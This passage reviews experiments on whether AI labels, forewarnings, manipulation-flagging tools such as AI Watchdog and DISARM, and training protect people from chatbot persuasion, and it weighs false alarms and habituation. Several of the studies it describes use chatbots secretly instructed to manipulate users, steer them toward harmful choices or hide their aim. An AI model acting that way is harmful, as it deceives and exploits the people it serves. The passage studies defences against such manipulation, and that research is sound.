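Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a notice reduces persuasion. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card and a banner saying that the content was AI-generated. A third was also told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to conceal this, and was shown those instructions.

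Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI label, but by only 6.3 among people who knew the chatbot's aim. People noticed the label, since nearly 98% remembered it afterwards. But almost everyone in the group without a label also realised they were talking to an AI, so the label gave people information they already had.

People who learned the chatbot's aim reported counterarguing about half a point more on a seven-point scale and were not significantly angrier. This fits the usual explanation of forewarning, which is that it leads people to counterargue. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that counterarguing caused the resistance.

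A "Sponsored" label is more informative than an AI label, because shoppers don't otherwise know which product someone has paid to promote. But in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels made little difference, possibly in part because the word "Sponsored" doesn't give readers a particular objection to look for.

How well a warning works probably also depends on the topic. Most of Salvi's participants cared so little about their book that they gave it up for a dollar. Wood and Quinn list six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people, and in five of them forewarning produced more resistance when the topic mattered more. In one of those five, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 SD among people with a personal stake and by 0.17 SD among the rest. People also know more objections on some subjects than on others. Ruth can recall objections to a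 tax increase, for example, but not to a novel she has never heard of.

An early warning helps if it gives people a chance to prepare, but it isn't always enough. Williams-Ceci's participants learned before they began writing that their writing assistant was biased, and their opinions still shifted. Autocomplete offers half a sentence at a time, which gives people little argument to object to. These explanations come from comparing different experiments, none of which varied wording, topic and timing together.

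### Tools that flag manipulation during a conversation

A warning at the start of a conversation can't show a user which later answers to distrust. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a program that monitors the chat and tries to flag those answers. A cartoon dog beside the chat window barks and names the suspected tactic. Only the version with dismissible warnings measurably reduced how often people followed manipulative recommendations.

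The clearest change was in which hotel people chose. The chatbot warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, which it described in a single plain sentence. Half of the people without the tool chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received dismissable warnings. Each group had only 30 people, but the result suggests that warnings can work even for shopping. People here could compare two named hotels and look up the ratings, so those who became suspicious had a way to check.

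People could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative one. Those who received the dismissable warnings were no more likely to say afterwards that manipulation had been present. A survey of only what people had noticed would therefore have missed the tool's benefit.

False alarms are a serious problem. Each participant saw 28 messages, 10 of which the researchers had planned to be manipulative. In the group with dismissable warnings, the program missed an average of 1.3 of those 10 and flagged 4.1 of the other 18, so about a third of its alarms (4.1 of 12.8) were for messages meant to be clean. Most of these alarms were mistakes, since human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly clean messages they checked.

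The proportion would be much worse in ordinary use, where manipulation is presumably rarer. Suppose one in 100 of Ruth's answers is manipulative and the program makes errors at the same rates:

false alarms a day: 39.6 × (4.1 ÷ 18) ≈ 9

correct alarms a day: 0.4 × (8.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.35

She would hear about 26 false alarms for every correct one, and would soon have good reason to ignore the dog.

Smith and colleagues tested DISARM, a tool that gives more detailed warnings. The 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After the third reply, people with the tool saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags under its replies named the kind of pressure it was using, and people could open a reply to see the suspect phrase and its purpose. The beliefs of people with the tool moved 3.3 points towards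 the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points among people without it.

The tool lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 SD compared with the control group, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52 SD. Even with the tags on screen, people offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

The 78% figure is a best case because the researchers made the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM simply displayed that choice. An independent tool would have to infer the tactic from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues had a language model do this, its labels hardly matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. Every participant also faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much good advice people would reject if the tool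 flagged an honest chatbot.

### Does learning how AI works help?

Training could protect people even when no tool is monitoring the conversation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model for about 15 minutes. Participants predicted the next word in a text, imitated model answers, and picked the reply that a reward system would rate best. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots, which asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no specific cause, or promoted a particular hotel.

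Among 274 participants, the training reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. The chatbot that asked for money without a cause persuaded 32.4% of the control group, and a 42% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 22%. But the margin of error barely rules out the possibility that the training had no effect, and participants knew that no real money would change hands.

It is also unclear why the training worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but neither those scores nor trust in AI explained the reduction in persuasion. The lesson included examples of manipulative messages, so it may have worked partly by forewarning people. Taking part in an exercise may also have left people more alert than watching a video did.

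Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested simpler training, a briefing on five manipulative tactics before the conversation. People who read it followed 60% of the manipulative recommendations, and those who also wrote an example of a manipulative message followed 59.3%. Neither figure was significantly below the control group's 71.7%, but with 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of that size.

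### Do warnings also block accurate persuasion?

A warning that makes people reject everything an AI says would protect them from lies but also keep them misinformed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides evidence that warnings can keep people misinformed. Its 2,144 American participants held beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Telling participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive overall and cut the share who gave up the misconception entirely from 34.4% to 22.1%.

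Participants argued with ChatGPT rather than dismissing it. Counterarguing helps people resist bad arguments, but here it also helped them hold on to mistaken beliefs. They also became slightly less trusting of AI and less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. A politician who wants supporters to ignore corrections could therefore gain by calling chatbots biased.

In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points among people who weren't warned and by 9.1 points among those told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers put the probability that the warned group kept at least half of the drop in belief at 97% or more. This is more reassuring than DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, but the experiment can't rule out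 a loss like the 28% they found, which would be about 3 points here.

| | What the AI argued for | Change without warning | Change with warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smith and colleagues** | A harmful hidden aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 78% |
| **Rauchfleisch and Jungherr** | One side of a policy debate | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| **Orchinik and Rand** | One side of a political debate | 8.4 points | 4.4 points | 48% |
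| **DiGiuseppe and Robison** | The economists' view | 1.20 on a 0–4 scale | 0.86 on a 0–4 scale | 28% |
| **Costello and colleagues** | Evidence against a conspiracy theory | 10.9 points | 9.1 points | 16%, possibly chance |

Warnings reduced persuasion less when the AI was correcting a mistake, which is desirable. But the experiments also differed in their warnings, subjects and models, and none randomly varied both the warning and whether the AI was arguing for something true. Two other findings count against this pattern. Fan and colleagues saw less persuasion in all three scenarios, including the appeal for a real charity. Wood and Quinn found no sign that the effect of forewarning depended on how strong the arguments were, although 17 experiments are too few to be sure.

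The difference matters because a warning that weakens all persuasion equally also makes people worse at telling true from false. In the earlier example, true messages moved Ruth 10 points and false ones moved her 4, a gap of 6. A warning that halved both would leave 5 and 2, a gap of only 3. If moving a point towards a truth does her as much good as moving a point towards a falsehood does harm, that warning would help her only if persuasion were harming her on balance. With a share *f* of the messages false, this requires:

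4*f* > 10(1 − *f*), so *f* > 0.71

Very few assistants are likely to be that misleading. A warning would be worth having almost anywhere if it halved the effect of false messages, from 4 to 2, but reduced the effect of true ones by only a sixth, from 10 to 8.3, because the gap between them would grow from 6 to 6.3. Until someone shows that warnings discriminate this well, the case for them is strongest where someone is probably trying to persuade the user, such as in a campaign's chatbot or a sponsored recommendation, and weak for ordinary answers.

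### Would a daily warning keep its force?

In all these experiments, participants were seeing the warning for the first time. Wood and Quinn included only experiments in which the message followed the warning within 15 minutes. More than half of the participants in the DISARM experiment used AI daily or almost daily, so warnings can work on frequent users the first time they see them. But no study described here has tested whether warnings keep working on habitual users who see them repeatedly over time.

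People stop paying attention to security warnings they see repeatedly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the same could happen to theirs. But Ruth might stop reading the warning and still remember that a company can instruct a chatbot to persuade her. She would still need to think of this when a chatbot tries to persuade her.

Before the main DISARM experiment, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. Participants rarely used a panel that was always on the screen, and thought repeated warnings could become a burden. The researchers therefore kept one compulsory notice and made the explanations optional. This should slow habituation, but it relies on people choosing to read the explanations, and those who use an assistant reflexively are the least likely to do so.
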